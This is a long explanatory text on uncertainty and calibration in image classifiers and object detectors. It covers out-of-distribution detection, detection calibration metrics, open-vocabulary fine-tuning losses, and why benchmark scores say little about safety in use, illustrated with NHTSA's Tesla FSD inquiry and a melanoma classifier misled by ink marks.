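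The best of the eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels had an FPR95 of 64.4%, with a sampling error of about ±4 points. ResNet-50's was 80.2%. No combination of network and method that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried, including models that match pictures with text, got below 51%. EVA-02, one of the most accurate classifiers, had an FPR95 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

These pictures are harder than most that a classifier would be given, because each had already fooled ImageNet's workers, and 55% show a close relative of the labelled class. The networks may also have seen some of these kinds of object in training. If the training set has the same share of such pictures, it contains about 17,000 of them, and some of its pictures labelled "electric ray" could also show Denison barbs.

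### What counts as unseen after pretraining?

A network trained only on ImageNet-1k has had no training labels for most objects outside the 1,000 classes. A network pretrained on more data may have seen such objects before. The full ImageNet collection, for example, has a class for fur seals, so a network pretrained on it and then fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes has learned to recognise an animal that counts as unknown in the test. It may also have trained on the pictures in ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion unlabelled web pictures, and very likely some of them show fur seals.

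Pretraining on the full collection improved detection on NINCO, especially for methods that use features. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in the gain between unknown classes that are in the collection and those that aren't. This suggests that pretraining helps by improving the network's features in general, not just by exposing it to those particular objects. More data didn't always help, though. Networks that started from CLIP were among the most accurate in the comparison but surprisingly poor at detecting unknown objects.

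For such models, "unknown" only means that the object isn't on the list of names. CLIP can classify with any list of names, so adding "fur seal" to the list makes the animal known without any training. NegLabel uses this by comparing the picture with many other words as well as the 1,000 class names. Its score is the class names' share of the total similarity. Suppose a picture of a fur seal has a similarity of 6 to "sea lion", 1 to the other class names together, 9 to the extra word "fur seal" and 1 to the other extra words together. Without the extra words, "sea lion" gets 6/7, or 86%. With them, the class names' share is 7/17, or 41%, and the detector can flag the picture.

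This works only if one of the extra words fits the object. NegLabel takes these words from WordNet and keeps those least similar to the class names, so it would probably leave out "fur seal".

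## How is uncertainty measured when a model must find objects?

A classifier gives one answer per picture, so there is one confidence score to check. A detector's output can be uncertain in several ways at once. On a foggy street, it may be unclear whether a grey shape is an object at all, whether it is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and where its legs end and the road begins. Most detectors give each box a single confidence score, which has to cover all three kinds of uncertainty.

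An object that the detector misses has no box and therefore no confidence score. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 90 of them are right. Its confidence matches its precision, even if the pictures contain 1,000 objects and it missed 910 of them.

### Comparing confidence with precision

The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the ECE used for classifiers, with boxes instead of pictures and precision instead of accuracy:

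D-ECE = Σ (boxes in group / all boxes) × |precision − average confidence|

The IoU threshold for a right box is usually 0.50.

In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), Fabian Küppers and colleagues also grouped boxes by position and size.

| Boxes with a confidence of 0.8 | Number | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Small | 100 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
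| All | 200 | 0.80 | 0 |

The D-ECE is 0 when detections are grouped by confidence alone, but 15 percentage points when they are also grouped by size. Someone who needs to spot distant pedestrians, who look small, would be relying on confidences that are 15 points too high.

As with ECE, chance affects the result more when the boxes are divided into more groups. Küppers and colleagues used 20 groups for confidence alone. For the full version, they divided confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height into five intervals each, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 groups. If 30,000 boxes were spread evenly over these groups, each would hold about ten. At a precision of 80%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points between confidence and precision. Two D-ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same grouping.

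D-ECE also treats a box that barely reaches the IoU threshold the same as one that fits perfectly. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) introduced a localisation-aware version, LaECE, which compares confidence with precision × average IoU. If 80% of the boxes in a group are correct and those boxes have an average IoU of 0.85, the group's average confidence should be 0.68 under LaECE and 0.80 under D-ECE. A detector can satisfy both measures only if its correct boxes fit perfectly, so users need to know which meaning of confidence the developers intended.

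Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, treat both as cases of one definition, in which the developer chooses how overlap translates into correctness. They also replace the groups with a smooth estimate that compares each box with others of similar confidence. The table gives their calibration errors on COCO, in percentage points, for boxes with confidence above 0.5.

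| Detector | AP | Error at IoU 0.50 | Error at IoU 0.75 | Average over ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.1 | 20.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| FCOS | 34.0 | 16.6 | 19.8 | 24.4 |
| RetinaNet | 30.8 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 21.9 |

Of the three detectors, the one with the highest AP is the worst calibrated. The other two, RetinaNet and FCOS, train with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest that focal loss explains the lower calibration errors of these two, but the three detectors also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this.

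Correcting confidences can improve AP only if it changes their order. A correction that depends on box size does this, and *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) tested one on COCO. The correction made little difference to detectors that first propose regions and then classify them, even with the best possible settings, and it seemed to help larger and stronger detectors less.

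### How sure is the detector of the box?

An ordinary detector outputs four coordinates with no indication of how far off they may be. A probabilistic detector outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate, which together describe a bell curve around the predicted edge. If x is the true position of the edge, a common training loss is

(x − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

For an edge that is off by 10 pixels, the loss is 13.2 if the spread σ is 2 pixels, 2.8 if it is 10 and 3.9 if it is 50. The loss is lowest when the spread matches the network's typical error.

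As with class confidence, a good fit in training doesn't guarantee a good fit on new pictures. One test is to count how often the true edge falls inside the interval that should contain it 95% of the time. If σ is half as large as it should be, the interval contains the edge only about 67% of the time. In *Can We Trust You?* (2019), Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues found miscalibrated intervals in a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes from laser distance measurements. They reduced the errors significantly with three correction methods.

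In his thesis, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), Küppers found that common detectors are miscalibrated for both an object's class and its position. He then used the detectors to track objects through video. A tracker combines each new box with a prediction from earlier frames, and gives the box more weight if its variance is small. Calibrating the uncertainties improved tracking significantly.

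Some of the error in a predicted box comes from the labels. When annotators at Sama redrew COCO's boxes, their version scored an AP of only 48.3 against the original. A well-calibrated variance on COCO must therefore also cover disagreement about where an object's edge is.

### One score for class, box and misses

In 2020 David Hall and colleagues proposed probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which combines these kinds of uncertainty without an IoU threshold.

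1. The label quality of a box is the probability that it gives to the object's true class.
2. For the spatial quality, the program uses the uncertain box to work out how likely each pixel is to lie inside it. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the object's pixels, subtracts a penalty for probability placed on the background, and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1.
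3. The quality of a match is √(label quality × spatial quality).
4. The program pairs boxes with objects so that the total quality is as high as possible, then calculates

PDQ = (sum of match qualities) / (matches + false alarms + missed objects)

Suppose a box cuts off 5% of a pedestrian's pixels. If the detector is nearly certain of the box's edges and gives those pixels a probability of one in a million, the spatial quality is 0.50. If the detector is less certain and gives a probability of 0.5 to those pixels and to an equal number of background pixels, the spatial quality is 0.93. Both boxes would get the same AP, because AP doesn't take uncertainty about the edges into account.

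False alarms also lower PDQ much more than they lower AP. In the earlier AP example, a detector output five boxes for three objects, and three of the boxes were right. If each match has a quality of 0.8, the PDQ is 2.4/5 = 0.48. Adding a thousand wrong boxes at the bottom of the list left AP at 0.756 but lowers PDQ to about 0.002. Developers therefore have to choose a confidence cut-off before they compute PDQ, as they would for a detector in use. The original form of PDQ counts a false alarm with 1% confidence the same as one with 99%.

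### COCO detectors on other pictures

Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, took two detectors pretrained on COCO, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and adapted them to ten traffic classes and, separately, to giraffes and elephants. They then tested the detectors on COCO and on Open Images, another large photograph collection. They judged the detectors' probabilities by the Brier score, where lower is better. They scored each missed object as if the detector had called it background with complete certainty, which gives the worst possible score of 2.

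| Detector and classes | AP on COCO | AP on Open Images | Brier score on COCO | Brier score on Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, traffic | 48.8 | 38.1 | 0.095 | 0.163 |
| Faster R-CNN, traffic | 47.3 | 38.7 | 0.312 | 0.434 |
| DETR, two animals | 70.1 | 71.8 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Faster R-CNN, two animals | 63.9 | 64.8 | 0.268 | 0.255 |

On Open Images, both detectors became less accurate on the traffic classes and their probabilities got worse. Both improved slightly on the animals, probably because the animals were about 50% bigger and there were fewer per picture.

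The traffic detectors' probabilities were about as spread out on Open Images as on COCO, so a user without labels would have seen no sign of the shift.

DETR's Brier scores are lower partly because they average in many easy cases. DETR outputs 100 boxes for every picture and correctly labels most of them as background. Faster R-CNN removes most of its boxes before the score is computed. When Huseljic and colleagues scored all of Faster R-CNN's raw boxes instead, its Brier score for traffic on COCO fell from 0.312 to 0.155.

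They conclude that removing boxes harms calibration. On the giraffes and elephants, Faster R-CNN was underconfident before this step and overconfident after it. To see how this can happen, suppose ten overlapping boxes surround a giraffe and one box surrounds a rock, all with a confidence of 0.8. If duplicates count as right, 10 of the 11 boxes are right, or 91%. Non-maximum suppression then keeps one box on the giraffe and the box on the rock, so half are right. The confidence is still 0.8, which was too low for the original set of boxes and is too high for the remaining two. A developer should therefore calibrate the boxes that the user will receive.

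### Train for calibration or correct it afterwards?

In 2023 several teams added a term to the training loss that penalises badly calibrated confidence. Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (*Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, 2023) run part of the network several times with dropout during training. The more the results vary, the less certain the network is. The extra term compares this certainty with how well the boxes fit, and compares the class probabilities with how often each class occurs.

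The table shows their results for FCOS. D-ECE is in percentage points, with detections grouped by confidence, position and size. The last row is for FCOS trained on PASCAL VOC photographs and tested on comics.

| Test pictures | AP | D-ECE, ordinary training | D-ECE, added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (AP50) | 54.9 | 15.42 | 14.94 |
| COCO with artificial damage (AP50) | 30.0 | 15.90 | 14.45 |
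| PASCAL VOC | 59.7 | 11.88 | 6.02 |
| Comics | 9.9 | 3.75 | 2.84 |

The gain was large on VOC but only half a point on COCO. For Deformable DETR, a stronger detector, D-ECE on COCO fell from 7.92 to 7.89.

The ordinary FCOS had a better D-ECE on comics than on photographs, although it was much worse at finding objects in comics. Missed objects don't affect D-ECE. The detector probably also output many boxes whose confidence and precision were both close to zero, which would make the average gap between the two small. A low D-ECE is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a new kind of picture.

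The 2023 studies found different effects from temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained model's confidence using a single number. Pathiraja and colleagues found that it raised FCOS's D-ECE on COCO from 15.42 to 17.34. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, Popordanoska and colleagues found that it lowered D-ECE from 13.2 to 12.0 for FCOS and from 12.5 to 11.1 for RetinaNet. The term they added to the training loss did equally well on RetinaNet but raised FCOS's D-ECE to 17.5, though it lowered the measure it was designed to improve. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) proposed another such term and reported lower calibration errors than strong alternatives on six datasets, including COCO.

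Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, argue that the usual way of making these comparisons is flawed, partly because AP and D-ECE often cover different sets of boxes. AP normally includes nearly all boxes, while D-ECE may include only those above a confidence cut-off. They also object that D-ECE depends on the cut-off. Popordanoska and colleagues, for example, found that one Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes had a calibration error of 28.5 points for boxes with a confidence above 0.5 and 22.6 for boxes above 0.1, a difference larger than most of the gains from training.

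Kuzucu and colleagues then tested simple corrections under fairer conditions. One was isotonic regression, which uses labelled pictures that the detector didn't train on to fit a step function that never decreases, from confidence to the share of boxes that are right. If boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, their new confidence is 0.7. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), isotonic regression gave a D-ECE on COCO more than 7 points lower than that of Cal-DETR, a detector trained to be calibrated.

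For ordinary COCO pictures, this is a strong reason to try the simple correction first. It needs no retraining and hardly affects AP, because it keeps the boxes in the same order apart from ties. But like a temperature, it is fitted to one source of pictures and does not adjust when the source changes.

*Correctness Metric Matters* concludes that training for calibration is worthwhile only if it teaches the detector something that later rescaling can't recover. The paper studies the detection of tiny people in infrared drone images. For a person 6 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 2 pixels gives an IoU of 0.50 and a shift of 3 pixels gives 0.33, so a one-pixel difference can determine whether the training treats a confident box as right or wrong. The paper replaces IoU with a measure of distance between boxes that is less sensitive to object size.

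### Refusing the whole picture

Calibrated confidence in each box is little help if mud covers the camera and the detector finds nothing. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania therefore proposed a broader test called self-aware object detection. The detector first accepts or rejects the whole picture. In the pictures it accepts, it must find objects accurately and with calibrated confidence, including when the pictures have changed.

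The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any part is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so a detector that accepts unsuitable pictures can't make up for it by being very accurate on the others.

One simple way to decide whether to reject a picture is to average the uncertainty of its three most confident boxes. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) object that this works only if the detector has found something. A detector may return no boxes because of heavy fog or because the road is empty, and this method can't distinguish the two.

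Their alternative measures the quality of the picture directly:

1. They damage clean training pictures with random combinations of blur, noise, compression and similar effects.
2. They train a small extra network on a detector's features. It learns to give similar outputs for different pictures with the same damage, and different outputs for different damage.
3. They average its outputs for clean pictures. The further a new picture's output is from this average, the more likely the picture is to be degraded.

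They tested it on COCO pictures with mixed artificial damage. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for telling damaged pictures from clean ones.

| Alarm based on | Mildest damage | Strongest damage |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spread of the boxes (best version) | 52.7 | 66.5 |
| Confidence of the top three boxes | 52.9 | 77.7 |
| Statistics of the detector's features (best version) | 64.4 | 86.2 |
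| The extra network | 88.6 | 97.1 |

With mild damage, confidence and box spread were barely better than guessing. The extra network had an advantage because it trained on damaged pictures, although the damage in the test was not identical. On real fog, snow and heavy rain, its AUROC ranged from about 64 to 97, and it did better when the training included artificial weather.

Becker and colleagues don't claim that the alarm predicts mistakes. A detector may still find every object in a slightly blurred picture, and it may fail on a sharp picture that shows an unfamiliar object.

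### Unlabelled objects become background

When developers train a detector, their program compares each candidate box with the labelled objects and assigns the target "background" to any box that matches none of them. COCO labels 80 categories, so everything else counts as background, including the street signs, doors and hats that its builders chose not to outline. Training on pictures that contain these objects therefore teaches the detector to ignore them.

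Detectors learn mostly from background. DETR outputs 100 boxes per picture and COCO has about seven objects per picture, so roughly 93 of the 100 training targets are "background". DETR's training normally gives these targets a weight of only 0.1. When Huseljic and colleagues raised the weight, calibration on giraffes and elephants improved and AP rose slightly. Calibration was best at a weight of 8.6. A higher weight helps with known classes, but it does not train the detector to recognize unknown ones.

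Both detectors confidently predicted background almost everywhere when tested on Open Images pictures that contained none of COCO's classes. A detector that has learned only cars and pedestrians can therefore give the same output for a flock of sheep on the road as for an empty road. An ImageNet classifier would at least give the sheep some label, and a user could check its confidence in that label.

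A detector sometimes draws a box around an unknown object and labels it as one of the classes it knows. In 2022 Xuefeng Du and colleagues trained a detector on VOC's 20 classes and ran it on COCO pictures that contained none of them. With a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of boxes on known objects, the detector also accepted about 71% of the boxes it drew on the new pictures. Their method, VOS, reduced that share to about 48% by creating artificial examples just outside the known classes and training the detector to recognise them as unfamiliar. These figures leave out any unknown objects that the detector didn't draw a box around.

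Open-world detection tests whether a detector can find objects from classes it hasn't learned. In a version that K. J. Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2021, a detector learns 20 classes and must box objects from COCO's other 60 classes and mark them as unknown. Their detector found about 5% of these objects, and PROB, a detector from 2023, found about 19%. Both rates are far too low for a system that relies on the detector to notice obstacles.

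### Detectors that take any list of names

An open-vocabulary detector accepts a list of names when it is used, much as CLIP does for classification. A user can add "deer", which isn't a COCO class, without retraining the detector, but still has to think of the right name. These detectors learn from much broader data than COCO, so they should be less likely to treat everything outside its 80 categories as background.

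Developers often fine-tune such a detector for a narrow task, and this can undo much of the benefit. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured how well detectors still covered 21,861 COCO objects from classes outside the new task. An object counts as covered if any of the detector's highest-ranked boxes, normally the top 300, fits it closely enough, whatever name the box has. These are the results for OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector.

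| Measure on objects outside the new task | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covered at IoU 0.50 | 98.0% | 78.0% |
| Covered at IoU 0.70 | 90.1% | 37.8% |
| AP | 55.6 | 7.2 |

OWLv2 still drew a box around most of the objects but rarely named them correctly. AP falls both when a detector misses an object and when it gives the object the wrong name, so AP alone would not have shown which failure occurred.

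Coverage also fell in the three other detectors that Bui and colleagues tested, while accuracy on the new task rose. Learning to treat unlabelled objects as background explained less than half of the drop in coverage. At the looser threshold, most of the drop came from boxes that the detector still produced but no longer ranked highly enough. At the stricter threshold, about half came from boxes that had moved.

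The test set for the new task can't be used to measure the loss, because it contains none of these objects. Two ways of fine-tuning that reached the same accuracy on the new task differed by 11.4 points in coverage. Calibration afterwards doesn't help, since rescaling all the confidences leaves the same 300 boxes ranked highest. Mixing a quarter of the original network's weights back into the fine-tuned one raised coverage in every case that Bui and colleagues tried, and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.5 points.

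## What can a benchmark score show about safety in use?

The test set for a fine-tuned detector's new task can't show which other objects the detector can no longer detect, and any benchmark score is similarly limited as evidence of safety. A test score estimates the average error over the test's mix of pictures. Safety in use depends on the mix of conditions the system encounters, how much harm each kind of error causes, and how badly the system performs in the worst of those conditions.

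Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from score to conclusion as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only together with assumptions A. If the inference is "the error rate on new pictures of this kind is about 2%", the usual conditions for a held-out test are enough, as long as the test is large. If it is "this detector is safe enough for this car", the assumptions also have to cover roads, weather, drivers and brakes, and more test pictures from the same source can't justify those added assumptions.

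To make this exact, divide scenes into conditions c, such as clear daylight, night and fog. Let p(c) be the share of each condition in the test, q(c) its share in use, and e(c) the model's error rate in it. Then

test error = Σ p(c) × e(c)

error in use = Σ q(c) × e(c)

expected harm = Σ q(c) × Σ e_k(c) × h_k(c)

In the last line, e_k(c) is the rate of error type k, such as missing a pedestrian, in condition c, and h_k(c) is the average harm that error causes in that condition. The inner sum covers all types of error. A benchmark measures the first line well. The second line equals the first if p and q are the same or if the model does equally well in every condition. Otherwise, the two are equal only by coincidence.

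### One model in two climates

Suppose model A gets 1.6% of ordinary scenes wrong and 40% of foggy ones. If 1% of the test scenes are foggy, its total error rate on the test is 0.99 × 1.6 + 0.01 × 40, or about 2.0%. On a coast where 30% of scenes are foggy, the same model's error rate is 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 40, or about 13%. The test result was correct, but only for a mix of scenes with much less fog than the coast has.

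Now add model B, which gets 2.5% of ordinary scenes wrong and 10% of foggy ones.

| Share of foggy scenes | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 13.1% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 40% | 10% |

Model A scores higher on the benchmark, but model B is better wherever more than about 3% of scenes are foggy. The last row also matters, because someone who drives to work on a foggy morning sees only foggy scenes.

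A developer who knew e(c) for every condition could reweight the errors to match the conditions of use. But general benchmarks seldom record the weather, and they contain few examples of rare conditions. A test set of 5,000 pictures, the size of COCO's 2017 validation set, has only 50 pictures of fog if 1% show it. The 95% interval is then about ±0.4 percentage points for model A's total error, but about ±14 points for its error in fog. Halving the error in fog would lower the total error only from 2.0% to 1.8%.

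An average also hides whether mistakes come in clusters. Imagine a braking system that fails only if the detector misses a pedestrian in three pictures in a row. If every picture had an independent 2% chance of a miss, that would happen 8 times in a million. With model A and 1% fog, it happens about 640 times in a million, nearly all of them in fog, since 0.01 × 0.4³ is 0.00064. That is 80 times as often for the same average error, and the true figure would be higher because whatever hides a pedestrian in one picture usually hides them in the next.

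A wrong label does harm only through what the car or the doctor does next. A car that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian but brakes for both may have done no harm. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends designing a system to minimise its expected decision cost, which is how bad the results of acting on its outputs are on average. If hitting someone is 19 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of a person ahead is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. As Canal and colleagues point out, the confidence then has to be accurate only near the cut-off. Measures such as ECE, which average over all levels of confidence, may reveal little about that narrow range, and calibration can also worsen when the pictures change. COCO's average precision does not take the consequences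 of mistakes into account.

### No failures in 5,000 pictures

A perfect score on 5,000 independent pictures shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,700. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 5,000 pictures, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0006. When there are no failures, the limit is approximately 3/n. A single failure among the 5,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 1,050.

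A car that processes ten pictures a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,700 would still allow more than 20 failures an hour. Most of them might do no harm because the next picture corrects them, but the test also can't show whether that happens.

The limit applies only to the kinds of pictures in the test. If 50 of the 5,000 were foggy, those 50 successes limit the failure rate in fog to about 1 in 17. If none were foggy, the test sets no limit for fog. The pictures must also be independent. At 30 frames a second, 5,000 consecutive video frames cover less than three minutes of one road in one kind of weather, so for this purpose they are closer to one picture than to 5,000.

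The same arithmetic makes rare harms very hard to rule out by testing alone. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

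### Equal scores, different networks

Developers can't always choose among models by their scores on the ordinary test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out pictures from the training source. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, but they can behave very differently under other conditions.

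A simplified version of the cow on the beach shows how this happens. Give each picture two cues, outline and grass, each worth +1 if it suggests a cow and −1 if it doesn't. The model's score is w × outline + (1 − w) × grass, and a positive score means "cow". If the two cues always agree in the training and test pictures, every value of w from 0 to 1 gives the same scores and 100% accuracy. A cow on a beach has the outline but no grass, so the model recognises it only if w is above one half. Since all these values fit the training data equally well, the one the model ends up with depends on incidental things such as the random starting weights.

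Real networks differ less starkly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. The copies averaged about 75.9% accuracy on ordinary validation pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On strongly pixelated pictures they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, two random copies would be more than 5 points apart on pixelated pictures about one time in seven. On ObjectNet's household photographs, the copies differed by only about 0.2 points. The spread between copies therefore depends on the kind of shift, and a developer can't know its size without measuring it.

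Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* separates this problem from two familiar ones, badly chosen training data and a task that doesn't match the intended use. Even with both fixed, models still vary from one training run to the next.

D'Amour and colleagues propose adding stress tests, which check for the behaviour that the application needs. A developer can report accuracy separately for each group of pictures, test on pictures from a different source, or change one feature of a picture and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The results hold only for the trained weights that were tested. A carmaker that retrains the network for a software update needs to repeat the stress tests, even if the new version's ordinary score is identical.

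### Why researchers still need the ordinary test

A low score on ordinary pictures is a good reason to reject a model for a task with similar pictures. A high score is some evidence of better accuracy on pictures that differ from the benchmark's, because scores on the benchmark and on such pictures often rise together along a nearly straight line when the models differ widely in accuracy. Someone choosing between AlexNet and a 2026 network for a foggy road, knowing only their ImageNet scores, should choose the newer one.

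Benchmarks also made progress measurable. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 two leading AI researchers, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, asked a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in one summer. Such promises were hard to check. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency that had paid for much of the work, began to require concrete tasks, public training data and tests on unseen examples. A shared test requires little of each team and lets researchers compare thousands of results. Robustness tests such as ImageNet-C and COCO-O also depend on this shared testing.

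This is a strong defence of benchmarks as a research tool. It supports a safety claim only where the straight-line relationship holds, and that relationship fails in some cases, such as tissue samples from a new hospital. The line also predicts only accuracy, while the harm from a given mistake depends on the road or clinic where it happens.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

The clearest official investigation of a camera system in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone to see the road ahead. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and the driver has to watch the road and take over when needed. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary inquiry into about 2.4 million cars in response to four reported crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway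 Visibility Conditions* (2024) records the opening of the inquiry.

The inquiry came to focus on what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver in time. It serves the same purpose as the whole-picture alarms in the previous section.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's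 analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, the agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as still under way in mid-October. The agency has raised concerns about a possible defect but has not determined that one exists.

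The questions show how much an investigator needs beyond a score. NHTSA wants to know:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare
- how long it takes from the moment an obscured stretch of road comes into view until the system recognises it, and until the driver gets an alert
- how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training, validation and test data contain
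- how often the visibility alarm was right and wrong, counting false alarms and misses separately
- whether changes to reduce needless braking led the system to miss more real hazards
- which kinds of poor visibility the system can't recognise at all

A score computed picture by picture can count a detection as a complete success even if it comes too late to prevent a crash. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, covers 60 metres in the two seconds its driver takes to react. If it then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs another 64 metres to stop, or 124 in all. If a system detects a stationary car 80 metres ahead and alerts the driver immediately, the driver has only 20 metres left for braking and hits the car at about 25 metres a second.

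These crashes show that poor visibility can cause both a camera system and its alarm to fail on public roads, but they don't establish how far distribution shift was responsible. NHTSA has published no accuracy figures for clear and obscured roads, and nine crashes don't give a rate without the distance driven in such conditions. The agency did ask for mileage by month and driving mode, and it suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. We also don't know how much fog or glare the training data contained, so the network may have been trained on many such images. Glare and dust can also remove the information from the picture, in which case no amount of training would reveal the car ahead. That explanation is weaker for the alarm, because a camera's near-total loss of visibility should be easier to detect than a car it can't see. The outcome also depends on how attentive each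 driver was.

### Ink next to a mole

D'Amour and colleagues cite an example from dermatology. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues reported in *JAMA Dermatology* on a neural network for recognising melanoma that was already on sale in Europe as a medical device. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. The team tested the network on pictures of 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without such marks. They also cropped the pictures close to the mole.

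| Pictures | Melanomas flagged, out of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

Ink raised the false alarms from 16% to 54% of the harmless moles. The moles were the same in every row, so different patients or harder cases can't explain the change. This is much better evidence of a shift in appearance than the crash reports provide. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common next to melanomas in the training pictures, which would make it a shortcut like the grass behind a cow. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the network without ink. Cropping gave fewer false alarms than leaving out the ink, so other things around the mole probably caused false alarms too.

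The experiment doesn't show how often inked pictures reached the network in clinics, or whether any patient had needless surgery. The network missed no melanoma when ink was present, so its error was in the less dangerous direction. But 23 melanomas are too few for a precise estimate of how many it would miss. Without ink it found 22 of the 23, or 96%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 99%.

A hospital could prevent this failure by photographing moles before marking them, or by cropping the pictures. But staff would first have to know that ink affects the network's output, and relying on ink would raise the network's score on an ordinary test set in which melanomas are marked with it.

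### What standards and the law ask for

To argue that a driving system is safe, engineers usually start by defining its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. This might be motorways in daylight with at least 200 metres of visibility. Tests can then deliberately sample that range, and the developer doesn't have to make claims about conditions outside it, such as fog.

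The restriction helps only if the system detects when it has left the range. Suppose model A on the foggy coast has an alarm that catches 90% of foggy scenes, raises no false alarms and hands the scenes it catches to a person. The model then handles the 70% of scenes that are clear and the 3% that are foggy but missed, and the person must be ready to take over the other 27%. The model's error rate falls from 13.1% on all scenes to 3.2% on those it still handles. If the alarm catches only half of the foggy scenes, that rate is 8.4%. Much of the safety argument therefore depends on how well the alarm and the person perform, which a classification or detection score doesn't measure.

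ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a software error. If a camera works as designed but can't see into a low sun, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones through varied testing and driving. They also have to justify accepting the risk that remains and keep monitoring the system after its release. A random test set contributes to this, but, like the 5,000 pictures, it is a poor way to find rare scenarios because it is likely to contain few of them.

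ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to the parts of a road vehicle that use AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for those parts from the needs of the whole vehicle. They also treat the datasets as part of the design and set requirements for what the data must cover. They then assemble the test results and other evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither document sets a pass mark on ImageNet, COCO or any other public benchmark, and both are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

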